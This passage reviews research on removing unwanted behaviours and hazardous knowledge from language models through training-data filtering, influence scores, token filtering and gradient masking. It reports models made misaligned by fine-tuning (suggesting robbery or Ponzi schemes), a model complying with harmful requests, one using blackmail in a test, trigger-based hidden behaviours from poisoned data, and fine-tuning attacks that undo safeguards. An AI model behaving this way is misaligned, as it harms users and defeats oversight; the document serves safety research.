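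The same doubt applies to the smallest grammar models. On sentences like "The boy hurt himself", filtering raised accuracy by 3.6 points in a model trained on 68 million tokens and lowered it by 2.7 points in one trained on 130 million. In the models that Dai and colleagues trained, accuracy on this type of sentence had a standard deviation of 7.9 points between initialisations. Chance is much less likely to explain the drops of 44 and 25 points in the two larger models.

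### Removing indirect evidence

Training sentences that contain a grammatical pattern are direct evidence for it, and sentences that lack the pattern but still help a model learn it are indirect evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues saw what looked like indirect evidence among the highest-scoring sentences, but it was Dai and colleagues who removed such evidence to see whether it mattered.

They trained five models on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia, varying only the starting parameters. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they scored every sentence with EK-FAC, using their margin loss as the target quantity. They then used hand-written rules to set aside the direct evidence and selected the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus. They retrained each model from its original starting parameters without the selected sentences.

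Accuracy on new sentence pairs fell further than after a matched random removal for every pattern and every model. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Five of the patterns had enough direct evidence to allow a removal of 60,000 sentences of that kind too. The table gives average accuracy for these five:

| Correct sentence | All data | Random removed | BM25 choice removed | Direct evidence removed | Indirect evidence removed |
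|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The dress crumples" | 92.6% | 93.1% | 93.0% | 92.3% | 89.9% |
| "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" | 90.1% | 90.1% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 80.4% |
| "Most cashiers are disliked" | 86.9% | 86.6% | 86.5% | 84.0% | 80.8% |
| "An actor arrived at at most 6 lakes" | 74.6% | 72.5% | 74.3% | 71.3% | 40.1% |
| "Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer" | 73.6% | 76.5% | 78.2% | 69.1% | 64.2% |

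Removing direct evidence did less damage than removing indirect evidence in every row. The comparison was unequal because the researchers chose the indirect evidence for its high scores and the direct evidence at random. They also removed only part of the direct evidence, as little as 13% for the sketch of lights. The fairest comparison is the last row, where they removed 87% of the direct evidence. Accuracy there fell by 4.5 points, compared with 9.4 when they removed the indirect evidence. Patil and colleagues, who designed the filtering rules, had earlier removed all the direct evidence for each pattern and generally found modest effects.

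Direct evidence made up at most 34% of the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences, and the median across the patterns was under 6%. It was far more common at the top of some rankings. For sentences such as "There aren't many lights darkening", it accounted for 90% of the top 100 but only 15% of the top 60,000. Someone who read only the top 100 would wrongly conclude that nearly all the influential data contained the pattern.

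The indirect evidence often resembled the pattern structurally. Across the 11 patterns for which Dai and colleagues could make the comparison, it met the structural conditions of the filtering rules at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. Some of it was actually direct evidence that the rules had missed. For example, one rule matches "this" or "those" before a noun from a fixed list, so it missed a sentence containing "those products". The researchers didn't check by hand how often this happened.

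### What a topic filter can miss

These results suggest a risk in filtering training data by topic. A topic filter finds text that mentions a dangerous subject, which corresponds to direct evidence. If a capability also depends on indirect evidence, a model can learn part of it from documents the filter misses. Influence scores can find some of those documents because they depend on how training on a text changes the target quantity rather than on its topic.

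The damage was also fairly specific. Removing a pattern's indirect evidence lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points relative to the full model, but lowered accuracy on other patterns by a median of only 0.3. The effect was larger between closely related patterns. For two that differ mainly in whether an adjective comes before the noun, removing the evidence for either one lowered accuracy on the other by about 8 points. These results are encouraging for someone who wants to remove one capability and keep the rest, although Dai and colleagues measured side effects only on grammar.

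For two of the patterns, the researchers also tried removing only the top 20,000 sentences. The extra drops were 5.4 and 1.9 points, compared with 8.6 and 3.2 when they removed 60,000, so the top third of the set produced about 60% of the effect.

But the removals mostly weakened what the models knew without suppressing it. The full models scored above 80% on eight patterns, and the retrained models still scored above 78% on seven of them. On the eighth, the use of "ever" after "only", accuracy fell from 82% to 42%. Dai and colleagues suggest that such a pattern may be more fragile than its test score indicates. The largest drops tended to be on patterns where the full models were already weak. The removals had the least effect on capabilities the models had mastered, which are the ones a developer would usually want to suppress.

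A low score after removal doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost a capability. On sentences such as "It's herself who Karen criticized", accuracy fell from 55% to 6%, far below the 50% expected by chance, because the retrained models usually assigned the wrong sentence a higher probability. Dai and colleagues accept that, for poorly learned patterns, the removal may only have shifted preferences between the fixed sentence frames that BLiMP uses.

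Neither study removed the direct evidence and the influential indirect evidence together. A developer would presumably remove both, and the effect could be much larger than that of removing either alone if each kind of evidence can make up for the loss of the other.

### From grammar to harmful capabilities

Dai and colleagues used small models but still needed 270 retrained models for their comparisons. Training these and the five original models took about 5,700 hours on H100 graphics processors, while computing the influence scores took 190 hours on less powerful ones. They say they lacked the resources to run this kind of test at a larger scale. Larger models may also draw on more abstract indirect evidence, if the trend they cite from earlier work on influence functions continues.

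Researchers sometimes use tail-patching, which takes less compute than retraining. They train the finished model a little further on the highest-scoring examples and measure how its predictions for the query change. *LoRIF* (2026) found that, for most attribution methods, this measure agreed closely with the linear datamodeling score on a small GPT-2 model, and then used it for models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. But tail-patching can't replace retraining as a test of removal, because it measures the effect of adding data. That effect may be large even for a duplicated document whose removal would change nothing.

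Grammar also differs from harmful skills in ways that could make removal easier or harder. Almost every sentence contains some grammar, so indirect evidence is plentiful. Knowledge of how to make a particular weapon may come from far fewer documents, which would make a small removal more effective. That knowledge may also rest on ordinary chemistry or biology that a developer wants to keep. A harmful task usually takes many correct steps, whereas these tests measure only which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability.

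Hazardous knowledge is probably more like factual knowledge than like grammar. In the experiments on facts, filtering left most of the model's knowledge intact, and at most about a third of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both things that a fact connects. Sindlinger and colleagues did not remove the highest-scoring sentences for those facts and retrain, so it is unclear whether influence scores would have found what the filter missed.

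## Removing a behaviour learned in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a much smaller data set, so researchers can repeat it dozens of times with different examples left out. The most direct tests of influence-guided removal have therefore come from fine-tuning, and several of them use emergent misalignment.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model also began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by fine-tuning on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong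 answers. A model fine-tuned on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Fine-tuning on the correct answers had no such effect.

Wang and colleagues think the cause lies in pretraining, where a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, some of them malicious. Bad advice is more likely to come from a malicious character, so fine-tuning can reduce the loss by strengthening that character, along with all its other habits. They used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature they call the "toxic persona". Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and decreasing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four open models. They searched a million web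 documents for the source of these features and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

If this explanation is right, the fine-tuning examples mostly bring out a character that the model had already learned. Many different examples could do that equally well, so the behaviour would be hard to suppress by removing a few of them.

### Ranking bad advice by influence

Paulo and colleagues tested whether some pieces of bad advice matter more than others. They used three of the data sets from Wang and colleagues, on cars, careers and education, and trained on 5,900 of the 6,000 examples in each. In most of their experiments, they fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, for one pass through the data. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

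To measure misalignment, Paulo and colleagues asked each model 44 questions and counted the answers that a language-model judge scored below 3 out of 9. Before fine-tuning, the judge rated over 95% of the answers as aligned. After fine-tuning on bad career advice, about 45% of the answers were misaligned. They then ranked the examples using the judge-weighted target quantity described earlier, removed a fifth of them and fine-tuned again.

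They trained 12 models for each removal, one for each combination of four random initialisations and three data orders. By the rough formula given earlier, 12 runs per condition are enough to detect a change of 5 percentage points if the standard deviation between runs is below about 6 points.

They compared influence scores with random removal and with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful prompts and responses. WildGuard labelled all the bad advice unsafe, so they ranked the examples by the probability it gave to that label.

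| Career advice removed | Misalignment rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | almost unchanged |
| Most influential 20%, by EK-FAC | about 40% |
| Least influential 20%, by EK-FAC | almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20%, by WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful 20%, by WildGuard | about 47% |

The influence scores clearly contain information that a general measure of harmfulness misses, but deleting more than a thousand of the most influential examples eliminated only about a ninth of the misaligned answers.

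Ranking by the cosine similarity of gradients worked nearly as well as EK-FAC. Ranking by the length of an example or by the model's loss on it worked poorly. Repeating some of the remaining examples, so that every model trained for the same number of steps, made almost no difference.

The most influential career advice was often absurd. One answer told a digital strategist to avoid all courses and post on social media at random. One of the least influential examples recommended a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. Another language model rated the advice on qualities such as wrongness and overconfidence, and both ratings correlated moderately with influence. But selecting examples by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence did. Paulo and colleagues have no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential.

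### Finding bad advice among good

In a further test, Paulo and colleagues mixed equal amounts of good and bad advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, while EK-FAC made more mistakes. Removing the 20% of examples ranked highest by EK-FAC still reduced misalignment slightly more than filtering with WildGuard, apparently because those examples included the bad advice with the most effect.

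EK-FAC did much worse in a similar test by Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, then removed half of the mixture using each of several methods:

| Method | Bad examples removed | Bad examples left | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.9% |
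| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe (a classifier trained on activations) | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.0% |

Knowing which bad examples are worst helps when a method can remove only 20% of the data. If it can remove half, it can succeed just by finding nearly all the bad examples, which a language model that reads each example does very well. This difference between the two tests doesn't fully explain the results, since EK-FAC removed more bad examples than the activation method and still left twice as much misalignment.

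Kowal and colleagues also reduced misalignment by filtering, but half of each of their data sets was harmful too. If all the bad examples are easy to recognise, a developer probably doesn't need influence scores to find them.

### When 5% of the data is enough

Paulo and colleagues also trained models on small parts of the bad career advice. One pass through 1% of it had little effect. But a random 5%, or about 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than the full data set. The misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60%, depending on how they chose the 5%.

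The influence scores predicted these differences well. When Paulo and colleagues divided the data into tenths by influence and trained on each separately, the most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than a random tenth, and the least influential produced one about 20 points lower. When they repeated examples to keep the number of training steps constant, the top 1% restored most of the misalignment, while the bottom 1% caused barely any.

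This redundancy makes it very hard to suppress the behaviour with a small removal. A random 5% of the data is enough to teach it, so deleting the other 95% at random achieves nothing. Even training on the mildest 5% selected left about one answer in five misaligned, compared with fewer than one in twenty before fine-tuning. To get back to the original rate, a developer would apparently have to delete more than 95% of the bad advice. Even when the scores rank the examples correctly, the smallest sufficient removal can be almost the whole data set.

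The outcome also depends on what else is in the training data. Wang and colleagues kept their data sets at 6,000 examples and varied the proportion of wrong answers. Misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, or when three quarters of the code was insecure. They measured no misalignment when 5% of the examples, or 300, were wrong. Paulo and colleagues saw the full effect with about the same number of bad examples and no other training data. The comparison is loose because the models, subjects and judges differed, but the gap is large. Deleting bad examples should therefore work much better when plenty of good ones remain to outweigh those the filter misses.

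It is unclear how many bad examples are safe to leave. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) found that GPT-4o became much less safe and less accurate when only 10% of its fine-tuning data was incorrect. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become more active at 5% incorrect data, although their tests still showed no misalignment. Thresholds from different studies are hard to compare. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured misalignment rate can shift substantially when a different judge or cut-off is applied to the same answers.

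### Scores from another model

A developer could save computation by scoring the data with a small model and using the scores to filter a large model's data, provided the scores transfer between the two. Paulo and colleagues tested how well scores transfer between models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families. All the models they fine-tuned became more misaligned, but the most influential examples differed from model to model. On car advice, the rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. On careers and education, some correlations were negative. Scores from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so chance explains only part of the differences between models.

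Results were more encouraging when Paulo and colleagues retrained OLMo after filtering its data with another model's scores. Removing the most influential examples usually still left less misalignment than removing the least influential, though the difference was generally smaller than with OLMo's own scores. Scores from models in the same family had no clear advantage, and the best substitute sometimes came from a different family. Another model's scores are therefore useful for a first pass, but a removal that works on one model needs to be tested again on the next.

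### Filtering realistic post-training data

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri studied a fault that arose by accident, whereas researchers built the data sets on bad advice to cause misalignment. OLMo 2 7B refused harmful requests after its first stage of fine-tuning. The next stage was direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of responses and makes the accepted one more likely relative to the rejected one. The model then often complied with a harmful request if it came with an instruction about format. For example, it always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied 95% of the time when the request included a 50-word limit.

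To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts on which the model had started to comply. For each one they subtracted the activations for the old response from those for the new response, and averaged the differences to get a direction v. They then scored each training pair by

cos( v, a(x, accepted) − a(x, rejected) )

where a(x, y) is the average activation for response y to prompt x, measured in the model before preference training. A high score means that the pair pushes the model in the direction of the fault. This closely resembles Projection Difference, described earlier, and needs no gradients.

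In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with an offensive request and the rejected one refused. GPT-4o had graded the responses when the data set was built, and the one with the highest grade became the accepted response. Xiao and Aranguri tried three changes to the data, retraining after each and testing on 120 separate prompts from real users:

| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Reduction in harmful responses |
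|---|---|
| Delete the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Delete every pair with a response from four of the 20 models that wrote the data | 84% |

The first result is among the best evidence that a fairly small removal can work on realistic data. Deleting 8% of the pairs removed most, but not all, of an unwanted behaviour without noticeably harming the model's mathematics or instruction-following, although the model refused slightly more harmless requests. The third change worked better but was probably much larger. It would have deleted about 37% of the pairs if the 20 models had contributed equally.

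The probe beat both a language-model judge and LESS, the gradient method mentioned earlier, when 30,000 pairs were removed, but both did better than the probe at the smallest removal tested. Scoring the whole data set on an H100 graphics processor took 12 hours with the probe and 128 hours with LESS.

Other behaviours have proved much harder to filter out. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples from its developers' data and tried to remove seven behaviours, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with EK-FAC, probes, activations and a language-model judge, and removed the top 10% or 25%. For most behaviours, this did no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples used "valid" alongside a word such as "feelings", yet removing 10% of the examples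 did not make the model use that wording less often.

Training on coding problems alone also produced most of the behaviours. Rosser and Lee therefore suspect that the model had already learned them before fine-tuning, and that almost any assistant-style data brings them out. But only 49% of their models' answers were usable, compared with 98% for the developers' version, so some of the measured changes may reflect how often a model acted as an assistant at all.

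Refusal was the exception. Fine-tuning on coding problems did not produce it, removing the top-ranked examples reduced it, and adding them to the coding data restored it. The fault that Xiao and Aranguri reduced also concerned refusal. Refusal may depend on a limited, recognisable part of the fine-tuning data, unlike a model's general manner. If so, it would be easier to repair by filtering and easier to lose by accident.

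### Deleting, downweighting and rewriting

Deletion is only one way to change an influential example. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared it with changing the example's weight and with replacing its response. The first two are versions of the same operation, which minimises

w₁ L(z₁, θ) + … + wₙ L(zₙ, θ)

with wᵢ = α for the selected examples and 1 for the rest. Setting α = 0 deletes them, a value between 0 and 1 downweights them, and a value above 1 gives them more weight. An influence function predicts an effect proportional to 1 − α, so halving an example's weight should do half as much as deleting it. Downweighting keeps some of the example's useful content, but where deletion has no effect there is little reason to expect more from a milder version of it.

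Rewriting keeps the prompt and trains the model on a different response. If gᵢ is the gradient for the original example and g̃ᵢ the gradient for the rewritten one, the same approximation gives

Δ ≈ (1/n) Σ H⁻¹ (gᵢ − g̃ᵢ)

where the sum runs over the rewritten examples. Deletion leaves out the second gradient. To see why that matters, suppose a model predicts the mean of 100 numbers, all equal to 10. Deleting ten of them leaves the mean at 10, because the other 90 carry the same information. Changing ten of them to 0 lowers the mean to 9. The formula gives the same answer: each original gradient is 0, each new one is 10, and ten of them shift the mean by −1. Redundancy defeats deletion, but rewritten examples actively pull against the copies that remain.

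Luo and colleagues mainly studied whether models decline to answer questions that have no known answer. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning data of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, with 300 separate questions as queries. They then changed 2.5% of the data, taken from the top of the ranking, the bottom or at random, and retrained with the data in the same order. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects that were sometimes opposite to what was intended, and other values of α didn't help. Rewriting the responses changed the behaviour as intended, and the effect was stronger for examples chosen by influence than for random ones.

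They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B. In the table, higher scores are better. The last column is a test of whether the model wrongly refuses harmless requests.

| Change to the selected examples | How they were selected | Disguised harmful requests | HarmBench (harmful requests) | XSTest (harmless requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
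| Deleted | Predicted to weaken refusal | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.516 |
| Deleted | Random | 0.763 | 0.806 | 0.600 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Predicted to weaken refusal | 0.831 | 0.838 | 0.368 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Predicted to strengthen refusal | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Random | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |

Deleting the examples that the scores marked as weakening refusal did not strengthen it. Rewriting examples worked better on the disguised requests but made little difference on HarmBench. It also made the model much more likely to refuse harmless requests. The largest gain came from rewriting examples that the scores marked as already helpful. The scores therefore seem to identify examples where a new response has a large effect, rather than examples whose removal would help. Luo and colleagues make the same distinction.

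Rewriting examples in the opposite direction did far more damage than deleting them. When the researchers rewrote the most helpful 2.5% to comply, the HarmBench score fell to 0.416. Scores on WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, stayed between 0.600 and 0.639 across all the changes, so the changes affected the model's willingness to help but barely altered its knowledge.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports a similar contrast without using influence scores. Researchers fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with responses written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The resulting model often doubted that the year was 2026, and it used blackmail in a contrived test. Both traits largely disappeared when the fine-tuning data instead contained other models' responses to the same prompts.

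The team then looked for the prompts responsible. They found 734 prompts whose responses mentioned dates and 540 prompts that involved role-play. Dropping the date prompts had almost no effect on the confusion about dates, and dropping the role-play prompts had almost no effect on blackmail. Replacing the Gemini responses in each group with another model's removed the corresponding trait. The researchers suggest that milder signs of a trait in the remaining responses may be enough to teach it.

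Rewriting the training documents can also fail to remove a behaviour. Rosser and Lee stripped the bold formatting from theirs, and the model used bold text as often as before. This was one informal experiment, but it fits their view that the habit came from earlier training.

A developer can also leave the original data alone and fine-tune the model further on good examples. Wang and colleagues did this with a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives reason for caution about such quick repairs, because the apparent ease of realignment in its experiments came largely from differences in response length. Once the lengths matched, the models could go back and forth between aligned and misaligned.

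### Harmless data that changes the effect of harmful data

Deleting the worst examples assumes that each has roughly the same effect whatever else is in the data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where this is badly wrong. They planted a trait in a fixed set of poisoned examples that shared a trigger, a feature of the prompt. In a harmless version of the experiment, the trait was answering in German. A model trained on the poisoned examples alone never showed it. When they added clean examples of the same kind, the model answered in German on up to 72% of prompts with the trigger and on none without it. They found the same pattern with misalignment, though the effect was smaller.

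Their explanation uses a simple regression. In the poisoned examples, the trigger always occurs together with the training task, so these examples alone can't establish which of the two goes with the trait. The clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the trait, and this contrast links the trait to the trigger.

The effects of the two sets are therefore not additive, since each does almost nothing alone but together they create a hidden behaviour. Someone who tested a suspicious cluster by training on it alone would wrongly conclude that it was harmless. Clarke and colleagues warn that this may limit safety methods that audit or filter training data in isolation. Influence scores computed on the full mixture might still identify the poisoned examples.

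Clean training data can also hide misalignment from tests run after a removal. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations that behaved well on standard questions but badly when the prompt resembled the harmful training data. On some questions, misalignment even fell as the share of insecure code rose. A filter that leaves a few bad examples among many good ones could produce the same kind of model. A retraining test should therefore include prompts that resemble the data the developer tried to remove, because a low rate of misalignment on ordinary questions may only show that the behaviour now needs a cue.

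## Removing a capability learned in pretraining

Luo and colleagues found that changing the fine-tuning data hardly affected what models knew about hazardous subjects. A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, so a developer who wants a model without some dangerous knowledge has to withhold the relevant text at that stage. Several research groups have trained models from scratch with such text removed. To choose the text, they mostly used a topic classifier (a small model that estimates whether a document concerns the unwanted subject) rather than influence scores.

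### Why developers filter by topic

Influence functions need a trained model, so a developer would have to train on all the data, compute a gradient for every training sequence, and then train again without the selected text. This takes roughly as much compute as three training runs. A topic classifier can filter the data before training starts and can add less than 1% to the compute for a single run. A smaller model could supply the influence scores, but Paulo and colleagues found that scores transfer only partly from one model to another.

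Classifiers also handle duplicates better than influence scores, which can miss them. A classifier gives every copy of a document the same label, so the filter deletes them all.

A topic filter deletes harmless text on the subject along with harmful text. It also keeps indirect evidence and can miss short passages inside documents about something else. Influence scores could in principle do better, but they could miss a dangerous document that has no bearing on the chosen queries. They are also largely untested as a way to choose what to remove from a large pretraining corpus.

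### Filtering out hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models to test whether filtering pretraining data could prevent them from learning biology relevant to weapons. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). They measured this knowledge with the biology questions in WMDP, which cover subjects close to biological weapons but are not dangerous themselves.

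Their filter has three steps:

1. A language model reads 24,453 biology documents collected for WMDP and lists their key terms, such as "pathogen".
2. A text search approves every training document that contains fewer than two of these terms.
3. A classifier, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the remaining documents and rejects those it considers hazardous.

The text search passed 91.58% of the pretraining documents, leaving about one in twelve for the classifier. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 H100 GPUs, and the classifier used 0.83% as much compute as training the model.

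In the main experiments, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier for the first 500 billion tokens of training and deleted every document that the text search had flagged, or 8.42% of the total. They then trained on another 50 billion tokens with a higher share of specialised and instructional text. For this phase, they compared the text search alone, which removed 9.36% of the documents, with the text search plus the classifier, which removed 4.96%. They repeated a little of the remaining data for the filtered models so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens, which means a shorter training run can't explain the differences between them.

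Both filters tended to delete too much. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) puts the precision of the *Deep Ignorance* classifier at 44% at 98% recall. For every 100 hazardous documents, a filter with those figures would catch 98 and also delete about 125 harmless ones.

Although 8.42% is a small share of the corpus, it amounts to about 42 billion tokens if the deleted documents were of average length. The real figure is probably higher, because longer documents are more likely to contain two of the listed terms. The experiment gives an upper bound on the amount of text that must be removed, and a more precise filter might succeed by removing much less.

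### What the filtered models lost

The WMDP questions are multiple-choice, and some are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, and O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it reached about 50%. They therefore made two stricter tests. The first excluded questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. The second used 1,076 questions and compared the probabilities that the model gave to each answer separately, without showing it the list of choices.

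On the first test, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when it processes hazardous text. On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering caused no apparent net loss on tests of other abilities, which covered common sense, reading comprehension and 53 non-biology subjects from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

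These results are much stronger than those of the grammar removals, probably in part because fewer documents teach hazardous biology. The filter also deleted a larger share of the corpus than Dai and colleagues did, and it targeted the direct evidence. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with an unfiltered one, not with a model that had lost a random 8% of its documents. But a random removal would be unlikely to remove knowledge of biology and leave everything else intact.

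The models were weak by current standards, and O'Brien and colleagues had not trained them to follow instructions. The questions also test recall of facts rather than the ability to guide someone through the practical steps of an attack.

### Attacks on the filtered models

Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can train it further, so a safeguard for such a model has to survive fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the same biology documents that had supplied the filter's key terms. This attack used 305 million tokens over about 10,000 steps and took 17 hours on two H200 graphics processors. The filtered models resisted it far better than models with post-training safeguards, which earlier attacks had usually undone within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous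 biology.

Ten thousand steps is still not a large attack. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get, since creating the WMDP data and tests cost over $200,000. Truly dangerous data might be even harder to produce, though nobody knows how much an attacker would need.

Filtering fails when the prompt supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asking the models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they could read the abstract, because they had lost particular facts but could still understand a scientific text. An AI agent with a search tool could look up such facts itself.

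Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstract. The combination also resisted other attacks better than either method alone. But no defence worked when the researchers fine-tuned the model and then gave it the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with a search tool may add little danger, because its user could search too. This argument is weaker if the model understands the papers better than its user does. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that the failure could be useful for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, because the developer could keep hazardous facts in a separate database and open it only to trusted researchers.

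Besides deleting documents, O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching the models false biology. They had Claude rewrite the hazardous documents and mixed the new versions into the last phase of training. The models then seemed slightly slower to learn the real facts during an attack, but training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous knowledge. The researchers suspect that biological-sounding text helped the models guess the answers. Luo and colleagues had more success with rewriting, but they were changing how models responded rather than which facts the models knew.

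### Filtering single tokens

Deleting whole documents wastes harmless text. A biography might include two sentences about its subject's cancer treatment, and a document filter has to keep or delete all of it. But even short passages can teach a model something. GPT-2 picked up basic French from scraps of French in some of the English pages it was trained on.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They lacked the resources to train models large enough to have dangerous capabilities, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in. They aimed to remove medicine but keep related subjects, especially biology. They labelled some text with the help of sparse autoencoder features, then trained a classifier that needs little compute to label the rest of the corpus.

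They tried two ways of withholding a medical token. One leaves the token in the text but removes it from the training loss:

L(θ) = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here mₜ is 0 if token t is medical and 1 otherwise. The model is not trained to predict the medical tokens, but they remain in the context it uses to predict later tokens. The other method also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, which removes it from the context. This withholds more medical information but leaves gaps in the text. Deleting a document has the same effect on the loss as setting mₜ to 0 for all of its tokens.

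Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering by training models with 521 million parameters, removing between 3% and 50% of the tokens. At any given loss on medical text, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology, so it could remove the same amount of medical ability with less damage to a related subject.

Rathi and Radford trained their largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, to answer questions, then tested them on medical exams and on questions people commonly search for online. Filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss on biology, other sciences or non-scientific subjects. The token-filtered model's written answers to medical questions were about a quarter as coherent and relevant as the unfiltered model's, and a tenth as likely to be correct. Document filtering did less damage to these answers. Token filtering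 had no major effect on the model's answers to ordinary instructions.

Rathi and Radford found that models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. This is evidence against a concern developers might have, that a model ignorant of a subject can't recognise requests it ought to refuse.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown measures

Rathi and Radford also express the loss of medical ability as a compute slowdown:

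slowdown = C / C₀

C is the computation used to train the filtered model, and C₀ is the computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. C₀ is read off the line in a log-log plot of loss against computation for unfiltered models of several sizes. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, replacing medical tokens with placeholders gave a slowdown of over 7,000, and deleting documents gave a slowdown of about 30.

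The slowdown grew with model size. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the unfiltered models' loss falls as a C^(−α) and the filtered models' loss as b C^(−β), where β is smaller than α because filtered models improve more slowly. Setting the two losses equal gives

slowdown = (b/a)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α)

If β is half of α, using 100 times as much computation makes the slowdown ten times as large. The larger filtered model still predicts medical text better than the smaller one, but it has fallen further behind an unfiltered model of its own size. This is what Rathi and Radford mean when they say filtering is more effective at scale.

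The slowdown of 7,000 reflects a much smaller relative difference in loss. When two models use the same amount of compute, the slowdown is the ratio of their losses raised to the power 1/α, and α is usually small. If α is 0.05, for illustration, a slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to a loss 56% higher than the unfiltered model's, and a slowdown of 30 to a loss 19% higher.

The exact number may also depend on extending the line below the smallest model that Rathi and Radford trained, which had 61 million parameters. When developers choose the best model size for a given amount of computation, computation grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, so an unfiltered model with 1/7,000 of the computation would have about 21 million parameters.

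The slowdown also doesn't measure how hard it would be to teach the filtered model medicine afterwards. An attacker starts from a model that has already learned language and biology, and can train it on medical text alone. In Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning attacks, token filtering was ten times as robust as a leading method for removing knowledge after training, which is a useful gain but far smaller than the 7,000-fold slowdown.

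Mislabelled tokens made the filter less effective. Rathi and Radford could partly make up for a poor classifier by lowering the threshold at which it labels a token medical, which catches more medical text but also removes more harmless text. With enough pretraining computation, even a low-quality classifier could be highly effective.

### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Shilov and colleagues, who worked mostly at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, dealt with labelling errors differently. Their method, selective gradient masking, keeps the unwanted text in the training data but tries to store what the model learns from it in a small set of parameters. They set those parameters to zero after training.

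Each layer of the model has some removable attention heads and hidden units, and the training procedure treats an example according to its label:

| Label | Parameters used to make the prediction | Parameters the example can change |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted subject | All | Removable only |
| Other subjects | All except the removable ones | All except the removable ones |
| Uncertain | All | All |

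Training on other subjects with the removable parameters switched off teaches the rest of the model to work without them. Otherwise, deleting them at the end could damage abilities the developer wants to keep.

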